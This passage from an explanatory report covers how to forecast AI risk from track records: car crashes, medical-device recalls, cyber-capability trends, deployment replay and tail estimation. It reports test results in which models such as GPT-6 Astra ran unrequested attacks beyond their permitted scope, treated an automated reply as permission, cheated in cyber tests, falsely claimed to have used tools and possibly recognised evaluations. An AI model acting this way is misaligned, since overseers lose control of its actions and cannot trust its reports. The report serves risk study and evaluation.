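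Pulling over after a minor crash is normally a safety feature because it gets the car out of traffic, and an analyst drawing an event tree might well have listed it as a safeguard. It became dangerous only because a person was trapped under the car, which is rare, and the crash was misclassified.

Cruise's fleet had driven about 5 million miles without human drivers by then. If nothing similar had happened before, the rule of three would have put the upper limit at one such event per 1.7 million miles. In its recall notice that November, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles without a software fix. On that estimate, the chance of at least one in 5 million miles was between 5% and 39%, so the fleet could easily have driven that far without one even though the flaw was present. A fleet with Waymo's current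 mileage would have between 3 and 27 such collisions on average.

The collision injured one person, but the company lost far more than it would have from an ordinary injury crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. California's regulator accused Cruise of withholding footage of the dragging, so part of the damage came from how managers responded. An analyst can't predict such damage from crashes per mile. The retailer's board has the same problem if it wants to estimate the total cost of a refund scandal, not only the value of the wrong refunds.

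### How the 510(k) route chooses a predecessor

Most medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route. In its submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the manufacturer names a similar device already on the market, called a predicate. The FDA clears the new device if the two are "substantially equivalent", meaning they have the same intended use and any differences in technology raise no new kinds of safety questions.

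For example, a company with software that flags possible strokes on brain scans could cite an earlier product that does the same. It would then compare the two and submit whatever tests the agency requires. But Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) note in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that this route does not require a prospective test on people.

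Substantial equivalence means that a new device is legally similar enough to an earlier one to be sold, but it doesn't mean that the two will fail equally often. Small differences can also add up when each device cites the one before it. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third of them originated from devices without AI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that a lack of clinical evidence for one device can carry over to every later device in the chain.

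### Whether a predicate's recalls predict new ones

Two studies published in the medical journal JAMA in January 2023 tested this. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) started with 156 devices that had a Class I recall from 2017 to 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious type of recall, used when a device is likely to cause serious harm or death. The researchers could identify the predicates of 127 devices, and 56 of those devices (44%) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall.

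That 44% comes from a sample of devices that had already failed, so it is not a forecast. A forecaster needs the share of devices with recalled predicates that go on to fail. The researchers came closer to this by looking at later devices and comparing them with matched controls. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4).

*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) used a much larger sample of 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018, and counted both Class I recalls and the less serious Class II recalls. By the end of 2020, manufacturers had recalled 11.4% of the devices. Citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls was associated with a 9.3 percentage point increase in the chance of recall (interval 2.8 to 15.8).

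This effect is large, but only 0.8% of the sample, about 280 devices, cited predicates with that many ongoing recalls. If about 21% of these were recalled, they account for roughly 60 of the 4,007 recalled devices. About 94% of all devices cited no predicate with an ongoing recall, so this warning sign was absent for most of the devices that were later recalled.

The studies measure different things, so their effect sizes are hard to compare. Neither shows that the predicate caused the later failure, since a careless manufacturer or a risky type of device could explain both recalls. A forecaster can use the association without knowing the cause, but only if the predicate is recalled before the forecast is made. An expert interviewed by RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory professionals, objected that nobody reviewing a new device can know that its predicate will later be recalled. The second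 study is more useful here because it looked at ongoing recalls.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (interval 1.6 to 4.7).

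Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of being recalled as devices from private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push publicly traded companies to launch early. A simpler explanation is that these companies tend to be larger and sell more units, so users have more chances to find a fault. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include how many patients each device was used on.

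Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices among 903 in nearly the same population, up to August 2024. Three more months of records may explain some of the gap between 43 and 60, but the two teams also matched devices to recalls separately, which involves judgment even with an official list of recalls.

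Ren and colleagues then estimated the chance of a recall given a device's features, which is the same kind of estimate as the formula in the first section. They did this for a typical radiology device that combines hardware and software. The safety notices in the table come from manufacturers and appear on the websites of European regulators:

| Features of the device | Chance of recall within a year | 95% interval |
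|---|---|---|
| Clinical study, no reported problems | 3.7% | 1.2–12.7% |
| No clinical study, no reported problems | 4.9% | 1.6–16.8% |
| No clinical study, safety notice about a usage problem | 48.8% | 9.8–98.3% |

The first two intervals overlap almost completely, and the third rules out very little. This isn't surprising with 43 recalls and more than 30 candidate features. The researchers also counted a feature as evidence of higher risk if the probability that it raised the risk was at least 80%, which is a weak standard.

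Another problem is that the analysis apparently doesn't require a safety notice to come before the recall. It records whether a device had a notice at any time before September 2024. If a manufacturer issued both for the same fault, the notice would seem to predict a recall that had already begun.

Updates matter for medical devices as they do for cars. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional approved modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* identifies software changes as a notable cause of AI device recalls. Some of the modifications may have been responses to existing faults, but the results are a reason to give a predecessor's record less weight after a major update.

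### Why recalls are an imperfect measure of harm

A manufacturer may recall a device before it hurts anyone, but it may also leave a harmful device on the market. If software misses a tumor and the radiologist misses it too, people may never connect the late diagnosis with the product. A company can also fix a fault with an ordinary update without labelling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues could not count those updates.

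Recalls also differ greatly in seriousness. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 197 of 3,194 devices had been recalled, but only 11 had a Class I recall, the most serious kind. The number of units recalled is no better a measure of harm than the number of recalls, because a recall of 100,000 units with a misleading label may matter less than a recall of ten faulty implants.

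Devices subject to stricter rules can even be recalled more often. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found that devices with premarket approval, a more demanding route that requires clinical trials, had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices. This is probably because the FDA reserves premarket approval for the riskiest products, such as those that keep patients alive. An analyst who compared only the recall rates might conclude that clinical trials make devices more dangerous.

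### Conditions that general-purpose AI lacks

Self-driving cars suit this kind of estimate because a mile is a fairly consistent unit of exposure. Miles differ by road and city, but analysts can adjust for that, as Waymo does. A conversation with a general-purpose model could be a request for a recipe or part of a cyberattack, so the rate of harm per conversation changes when people use the model for different things.

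Crashes are also easier to find than harms from a general-purpose model, because they happen at a known time and place and the operator must report even minor ones. When a general-purpose model gives bad advice, the harm may occur months later in another company, and the developer may never hear of it. Human drivers provide a benchmark for self-driving cars because they do the same task on the same streets, whereas a model that does thousands of tasks has no single human equivalent.

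Each medical device has a stated intended use, a documented predecessor and a regulator that records its recalls. A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use, and its developer doesn't have to show that it is equivalent to an earlier model.

The retailer's agent is closer to a self-driving car than a general-purpose model is. The firm can count refund requests, which are a more consistent unit than conversations, and compare the agent's error rate with that of its human staff. Staff can also check refunds at random to find errors that no customer has reported. If they check 3,000 and find no wrong payment, the error rate is probably below 0.1%. But the check would not detect a scheme that affects one refund in a million, and staff would have to repeat it after a major change to the agent.

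## Whether tests of one model predict the next

The retailer's vendor may replace the model behind the agent several times a year, and each replacement makes the agent's record less informative. But developers and outside testers often run new models through the same tests as earlier ones, so some results exist before a model has any record of use. The retailer could try to extrapolate from earlier models to predict what the new one will be able to do and how often it will misbehave. Tests of the new model could also show how it is likely to behave over millions of conversations, without data from earlier models.

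### Predicting capability from earlier models

Researchers used to study how performance grows with computing power by training many models of different sizes, which is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) instead used about 100 public models and reduced each model's scores on standard tests to a few numbers that measure its general capability. Developers differ in how much capability they get from a given amount of computing, but Ruan found that performance on harder tasks depends on capability in much the same way for all their models.

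The relationship is usually an S-shaped curve. With a single capability score S, it can be written as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bS))

In an invented example, models with capability scores of 1, 2 and 3 resolve 5%, 13% and 28% of the retailer's hardest refund disputes. A curve with b = 1 fits these rates and predicts 74% for a model with a score of 5. A straight line through the last two rates predicts 58%.

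Ruan reports that this approach precisely predicted how well models such as GPT-4 worked as agents, using their scores on simpler tests, but GPT-4 was already on the market. Forecasts made before the models they cover are a harder test, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has made several for cyberattack skills.

AISI measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. For example, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. It then fits an exponential curve to the task lengths of the best models over time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every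 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

The revision greatly changes a forecast. Starting from 16 minutes, doubling every 8 months gives about two hours after two years, while doubling every 4.7 months gives about nine hours.

AISI checked how much its February estimate of the doubling time depended on any one model. Leaving out a single model moved the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range measures sensitivity to past data, not forecast error. AISI's estimate from three months earlier falls outside it, and the next two models did not follow the trend. AISI describes the curve as an imperfect model and not a prediction.

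The tests also had few difficult tasks left. Only six took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because success rates without the limit were too high for it to calculate a task length. Such limits affect scores, and AISI reports elsewhere that raising them also changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

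Other estimates also indicate that progress has sped up. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. Using results from METR, a research nonprofit, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident about the direction of change, but much less so about what the next model will be able to do.

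### A forecast that failed within the year

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. In December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

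A mistake in the setup probably helped the models. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that it gave them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The network they broke into was therefore easier than the one AISI had made its forecast about. But the mistake wasn't the only reason the forecast failed. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that cyber capabilities outran AISI's forecasts throughout 2026, even though AISI kept raising them.

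A jump from no successes to complete success can also come from steady improvement. One of AISI's earlier simulated attacks has 32 steps. If a model must get every step right and the steps are independent, a 90% success rate per step gives a 3% chance of finishing, and a 99% rate gives a 72% chance. An analyst who knows only how often earlier models finished would see almost no progress until shortly before a model succeeds, so the number of steps each model completed is a better basis for a forecast. Real steps are not independent, and a model that fails at one may find another route.

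Versions of a model with the same name can also differ in capability. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview could complete an attack simulation that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The retailer should therefore ask its vendor which version a published test used.

### Predicting misbehavior from earlier models

A more capable model may follow its instructions better or worse than its predecessor, so a capability trend doesn't settle how often it will misbehave. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether it would attack software outside the permitted scope of a security exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed such an attack:

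| Model | Share of runs with an unrequested attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

The exercise was simulated, so the models touched no live systems. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor could have refused, so the rate might be lower with one present. But Astra occasionally completed an attack even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

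An analyst who assumed that Astra would behave like Sol would have underestimated Astra's attack rate by a factor of 4.6. The difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance. If AISI ran each model 48 times, the smallest equal number of runs that gives both percentages, Sol completed 3 attacks and Astra 14, with 95% intervals of about 1% to 17% for Sol and 17% to 44% for Astra. The absence of attacks by GPT-5.5 would be weaker evidence, because 48 runs without an attack are compatible with a rate as high as 6%.

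The comparison partly reflects skill, since a model must be a capable attacker to complete an attack. But AISI found that Astra engaged in more unsanctioned attack activity in general, so greater skill is probably not the whole explanation.

Other tests point the opposite way. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI also tested whether models obey harmful instructions that other agents leave on a message board, and that Sol obeyed 52% of the time and Astra 0%.

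The difference was much smaller in OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work. Serious misbehavior was about half as common with Astra as with Sol, and milder misbehavior was almost equally common. The LessWrong post argues that this pattern fits a developer who fixes known failures one at a time without removing their underlying cause, and that other explanations are hard to find. The second claim is too strong, because tests designed to provoke a failure produce high failure rates at first, which leave more room for improvement, and Astra may have recognized the tests. The pattern is still a problem for forecasting, because once a developer has trained a model to avoid a known failure, a good result on tests of that failure is weak evidence about failures the developer hasn't targeted.

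A single model's measured rate depends heavily on the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity test runs, where cheating means taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. Sol's measured rate of exceeding its limits was 6.3%, 12.6% or 48%, depending on the situation and on whether the testers counted attempts or completed attacks. An analyst comparing two models needs results from the same test, and has no obvious way to decide which rate would apply to a refund agent.

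AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and its agents had already taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a test earlier in 2026. AISI thinks past incidents help testers decide what to look for. But testers must also find failures that no earlier model has had, and AISI calls this an urgent and open technical question.

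### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has developed a method that addresses part of this problem by using real conversations instead of invented tests. The conversations come from a predecessor and the replies from the new model:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
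3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and count the known kinds.
4. After release, count the same kinds in real conversations and compare the rates with the forecast.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

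| Misbehavior | Rate for the previous model | Replay forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about using tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the replay system had copied the product perfectly.

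In 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. OpenAI's older tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble in the past, were right in 7 of the 13. The 95% interval for 12 out of 13 runs from 64% to nearly 100%, and the cases are not fully independent because the same kinds of content recur across releases. The 13 cases exclude calculator hacking and other forms of deception. With these included, the method's accuracy was 84%.

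Replay did not clearly improve on the much simpler forecast that the new model would have the same rates as the old one. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay was more accurate for 8. That comparison favors replay, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly when rates change a lot, and nobody knows in advance which rates will.

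Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and scoring rules in advance, which makes these results more credible. They updated the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the figures they used for comparison, and both corrections made their method look worse.

They also found that the rate often varied more from week to week for a single model than it did from one model to the next. Updates to the model's instructions explain some of this variation. So even a perfect measurement of the new model in its first week may not predict its rate in the third month, especially if customers start using it differently.

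Replay is harder for agents, because their actions have effects. If the retailer replayed last month's refund requests with a new agent, it could not let the agent pay customers again. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's employees. A second model simulated the responses of the agent's tools, using the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Another model was used to distinguish the simulated work from the real work. It mistook the simulation for real work 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation was therefore realistic by one model's judgment, but this doesn't show that rare failures would occur in it as often as in real use.

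One advantage of replaying conversations over running ordinary tests is that models are less likely to notice they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to identify evaluations, it classified at least 98.9% of ordinary test runs as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. For a customer-service agent, the retailer's own recent conversations would be a better source than either.

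### The limits of replay for rare failures

A replay of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. If no failure appears, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 per million, or 6 a year on the retailer's line.

The search reliably finds a new kind of failure only if that failure is even more common. Williams and colleagues calculated that, with about 700,000 replies, they could expect to detect any new kind with a rate above 0.0029%, assuming that their search finds everything that occurs at least ten times. A failure just below that rate would happen about 57 times in two million replies.

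Testers can look for rare failures more efficiently by choosing conversations where trouble is likely and then correcting for that choice. If they make a type of conversation 1,000 times as common in the test as in real use, each failure in it counts as one thousandth of a failure. But no selection of old conversations can show what a model would do with a tool that no earlier model had.

### Estimating the worst of a million queries

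*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small test of one model to much wider use of the same model. A model's answers to the same query vary, so each query has some probability, often tiny, of producing a given bad behavior. Jones and colleagues use repeated answers to estimate this probability for every test query, then use the ten highest values to forecast the probability for the worst query in a much larger set.

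Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the tail estimates in an earlier section, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls in a straight line as that score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

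A simplified example with two points instead of ten shows how this works. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth-worst has a one in a million chance (10⁻⁶) of making the agent reveal another customer's address, and the worst has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The tenth-worst of 1,000 is roughly what we would expect as the worst of 100. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries therefore changed the exponent from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds. Under the straight-line assumption, each further tenfold increase multiplies the exponent by two thirds again:

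| Number of queries | Chance of a leak from the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

A test in which the agent answered 1,000 queries once each would probably produce no leaks, but the trend suggests that one query in a million has a 6.5% chance of causing a leak.

Jones and colleagues warn that forecasts based on so few values are sensitive to which test queries happen to be chosen. In the example, changing the worst query's probability from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 would raise the final forecast from 6.5% to 42%. Changing it to one in 100,000 would lower the forecast to 0.13%. Using ten values makes the estimate steadier, but it still depends on the same small group of queries.

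The method also assumes that real queries resemble the test queries. A fraudster who searches for wording that produces a leak isn't drawing queries at random, so they could find one that works much sooner than the forecast implies.

### Whether models differ in how severe their errors are

A forecast of the number of errors leaves out their severity. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The questions covered eight fields, including law, finance and biology, at five levels of difficulty. Other language models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication) in steps of 0.5. Three human experts checked a sample of 519 answers, and their average scores were much more consistent than those of the scoring models.

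Wang compared five mathematical shapes for each model's error scores:

| Best-fitting shape | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Stretched exponential | 13 |
| Truncated power law | 4 |
| Exponential | 4 |
| Pure power law | 0 |
| Lognormal | 0 |

A stretched exponential can fall more slowly than an ordinary exponential but still falls faster than any power law. A truncated power law follows a power law at first and then drops off. So for 17 of the 21 models, severe errors were more common than they would be under an exponential curve.

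These results can't show whether the harm from errors has a heavy tail. A tail index describes what happens as losses grow without limit, but the scale stops at 4 and has only eight values above zero. An invented court ruling that costs a law firm $10,000 and one that costs it $10 million could both score 4, so the scale misses the differences that matter most for a risk profile. Wang acknowledges that a bounded scale can't support claims about the far tail and uses "heavy-tailed" only to mean a decline slower than exponential on this scale.

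The scores also have no fixed value in money, and the test does not show how much the harm grows with each extra point. Wang summarizes the tail with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes, in which the number of errors scoring at least m is proportional to 10^(−bm). A smaller b means severe errors are relatively more common. If each extra point multiplies the harm by 10^c, the harm follows a power law with tail index α = b/c as long as the pattern continues. With b = 0.9, a tenfold increase in harm per point gives an α of 0.9 and an infinite mean, while a threefold increase gives an α of 1.9 and a finite mean.

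Wang's main finding is that models with similar error rates can differ in how severe their errors are. In the human scores, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but non-overlapping intervals for the slope b. The clearest example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both erred on 58.6% of questions. Each additional point of severity made errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and about 13 times rarer for Ministral, a difference of 0.47 in b.

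Part of the difference between models may come from the method, which sets a different starting score for each model's tail. In the results scored by language models, the tail started at 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral, so their slopes describe different parts of the scale. When Wang started every tail at 2.5, 27 pairs of models still differed. Only two pairs differed when every tail started at 3.0, but few errors score that high.

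Model size doesn't reliably predict severity. Among models that use all their parameters for each answer, larger ones had relatively more severe errors in the human scores, with a rank correlation of −0.86 between size and b. With the language models' scores, the correlation was −0.56 when the method chose where each tail started, but +0.79 when every tail started at 0.5. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small errors but a relatively high share of severe ones. That is possible, but a forecaster would need to know which starting point is right before using size to predict b.

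The most direct comparison between a model and its predecessor is also unclear. Wang reports no significant change from DeepSeek-V3.1 to DeepSeek-V3.2, yet lists slopes of 0.94 for the first and 0.60 for the second, with intervals that don't overlap. The slopes have different starting points, which may explain the contradiction.

Wang then tried to predict severe errors on hard questions from errors on easy ones, much as Henderson and colleagues used small cyber events to estimate large ones. The predictions ranked the models somewhat better than chance, but only 4 of 21 were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and the other 17 were all too low. The slope was about the same for easy and hard questions, but errors of every severity were more common on hard questions. The retailer would have the same problem if it tested an agent on routine refunds and then gave it disputed ones.

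### Why test scores don't convert directly into harm

Scores on OpenAI's older tests can be only loosely related to how often a model fails in real use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on difficult test prompts about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero, but the rate of such failures in real conversations fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies.

Williams and colleagues tried to convert these test scores into real rates. For each kind of content, they fitted a line through the results of three earlier models:

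log(real rate) = a + b × log(test failure rate)

The line fitted to three predecessors predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies for non-violent wrongdoing in GPT-5.4, too low by a factor of 16. It did well for violent content, predicting 12.1 when the actual rate was 13.7. Three models are very few for fitting a line with two unknowns, and the relationship may change whenever a developer trains a model to handle the prompts in the test.

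A bad reply causes harm only if someone acts on it or fails to stop the agent, so even an accurate rate of bad replies doesn't measure the rate of harm. Attacks depend on more steps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI disabled the models' safeguards and that nobody was defending the Zero Energy network. To cause similar damage outside a test, an attacker would usually need to get past a developer's safeguards, find a way into a network, and avoid its security team.

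Suppose 50 criminal groups try to use a model against a certain kind of company each year. If 10% of them get past the safeguards, 20% of those find a way in, and security staff stop 90% of the groups that get in, there will be an average of 0.1 successful attacks a year. If the staff stop only half, the average will be 0.5. Both figures assume that the model always succeeds once it is inside and unopposed, which is roughly what Zero Energy measured. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the other numbers, which the test doesn't measure.

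The test could also understate the danger. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a skilled human attacker, and thinks larger budgets or better supporting software could improve their results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But the Centre also says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. An analyst therefore can't get a cautious estimate of harm just by adjusting the test score in one direction.

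For wrong refunds, the retailer can avoid most of these difficulties. It can replay 100,000 recent requests with the new agent, compare each decision with the correct one, and add up the money the agent would have paid by mistake. It can't do the same for leaked data or bad advice, because a reply that costs a customer nothing may look as bad as one that costs thousands of dollars.

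## Estimates built from borrowed distributions and expert judgement

When tests and past losses leave gaps, an analyst can borrow a loss distribution from another process or ask experts to estimate the missing numbers. Both methods produce a complete risk profile even when the analyst knows little about the system, so it is important to check which parts come from data.

### Lookalike distributions

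A lookalike distribution, in Perrier's term, is one that an analyst fits to a similar process and borrows for an AI system. The retailer could borrow the losses that human staff cause when they issue refunds. Because an AI agent may also fail in ways that people don't, Perrier adds a small chance of an extreme loss:

F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_known(t) + ε × F_Z(t)

Each F(t) is the chance that the loss is at most t. F_known is the borrowed distribution, ε is the chance of a failure specific to AI, and Z is the heavy-tailed loss from such a failure. Perrier leaves ε and the heaviness of the tail to expert judgment until data on the AI system arrive.

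In an invented example, staff errors never cost more than $10 million in a year. Failures specific to AI cost at least $100,000 and follow a power law with tail index α. The chance of losing more than $10 million is then ε × 100^(−α):

| Yearly chance of an AI-specific failure (ε) | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

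The highest estimate is 500 times the lowest, and the staff records don't affect any of the estimates. The borrowed distribution helps with ordinary losses, but the two guesses determine the tail.

Perrier also suggests starting with the old process's distribution unchanged and refitting it as data on the AI system accumulate. Maximum likelihood uses only the new data, so the first refit discards the borrowed distribution, whereas a Bayesian update keeps it through partial pooling. Perrier then recommends a goodness-of-fit test to check whether the distribution still has the right shape, but such a test can easily miss rare failures. If 2% of runs fail badly, there is a 55% chance that the first 30 runs include no such failure.

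In an appendix, the paper proposes asking a language model to make up outcomes and treating them as observations. The sample prompt is a request for five forecasting errors from a system that is usually accurate but "occasionally produces large outliers". The prompt already contains the assumption the data are supposed to test. Asking for 5,000 errors instead of five would make the fitted curve look more precise without adding any evidence about the real system.

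### A simulated warehouse

To demonstrate the method, Perrier simulates a delivery business that forecasts demand, picks items in a warehouse and delivers them. Without AI, forecasting errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 15%. Picking takes 10 units of time on average, and delivery takes about 3.

AI improves the usual result at every stage. The standard deviation of forecasting errors falls to 10%, average picking time to 8 and average delivery time to about 2.4. But each AI stage also has a small chance of an extreme result, about 2% for forecasting and picking.

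The stages affect one another, and Perrier models this in two ways. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. The simulation uses a Gaussian copula, which works as follows:

1. Draw three correlated values from normal curves, one for each stage.
2. Convert each value to a percentile, such as the 80th.
3. Look up that percentile in the stage's own distribution.
4. Add the three results to get a total, and repeat many times.

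The results are below. The 95% value at risk is the amount the total stays within 95% of the time. Expected shortfall is the average total in the worst 5% of cases.

| Copula model | Mean | Chance of a total above 30 | 95% value at risk | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.97 | 17% | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| AI for picking only | 10.86 | 11% | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| AI at every stage | 11.83 | 5% | 30.58 | 63.09 |

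With AI at every stage, value at risk falls by 29% but expected shortfall rises by 25%. This is possible because value at risk doesn't measure how bad the worst 5% of cases are. If 98 days out of 100 have a delay of 10 units and two have a delay of 1,000, the 95% value at risk is only 10, while the expected shortfall is 406.

Perrier's other model is a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The states are normal operation, minor failure and major failure, and each has its own distribution of costs.

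| Markov model | Mean | Chance of a total above 100 | 95% value at risk | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 39.57 | 4% | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| AI for picking only | 40.36 | 6% | 127.64 | 165.64 |
| AI at every stage | 43.94 | 11% | 166.60 | 210.77 |

Here AI makes every measure worse, because Perrier assumes that it allows a system to go directly from normal operation to major failure. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system without AI has a 4% chance of a minor failure at each stage, and staff repair 90% of these before the next stage, while the rest become major. The chance of a major failure over three stages is about 0.8%. If AI halves the rate of minor failures but adds a 0.5% chance per stage of going directly to a major one, the chance of a major failure rises to 1.9%.

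The two models disagree about whether AI raises or lowers value at risk, but the choice between a copula and a Markov chain may not be the cause. Even without AI, the Markov model's mean is three times the copula model's, so the two models do not describe the same business. Perrier concludes that AI "typically lowers mean outcomes", which fits the copula results but contradicts the Markov ones.

All the inputs are assumptions, and the paper doesn't state the sizes of the extreme picking and delivery delays, the correlations or the transition probabilities. One stated input is also wrong for its purpose, because it makes the "extreme" forecasting errors usually smaller than the ordinary ones. The extreme errors, which apply when the forecaster fails, come from a lognormal distribution with a mean of 3.74, while the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10 and an average size of about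 8.

The copula simulation also appears to let negative forecasting errors reduce the total delay. Average picking and delivery times without AI add up to 13.1, almost the same as the reported mean of 12.97, so positive and negative forecasting errors must offset each other in the total. An error of −15% would then remove 15 units of delay, although Perrier says that both overstocking and understocking can slow picking.

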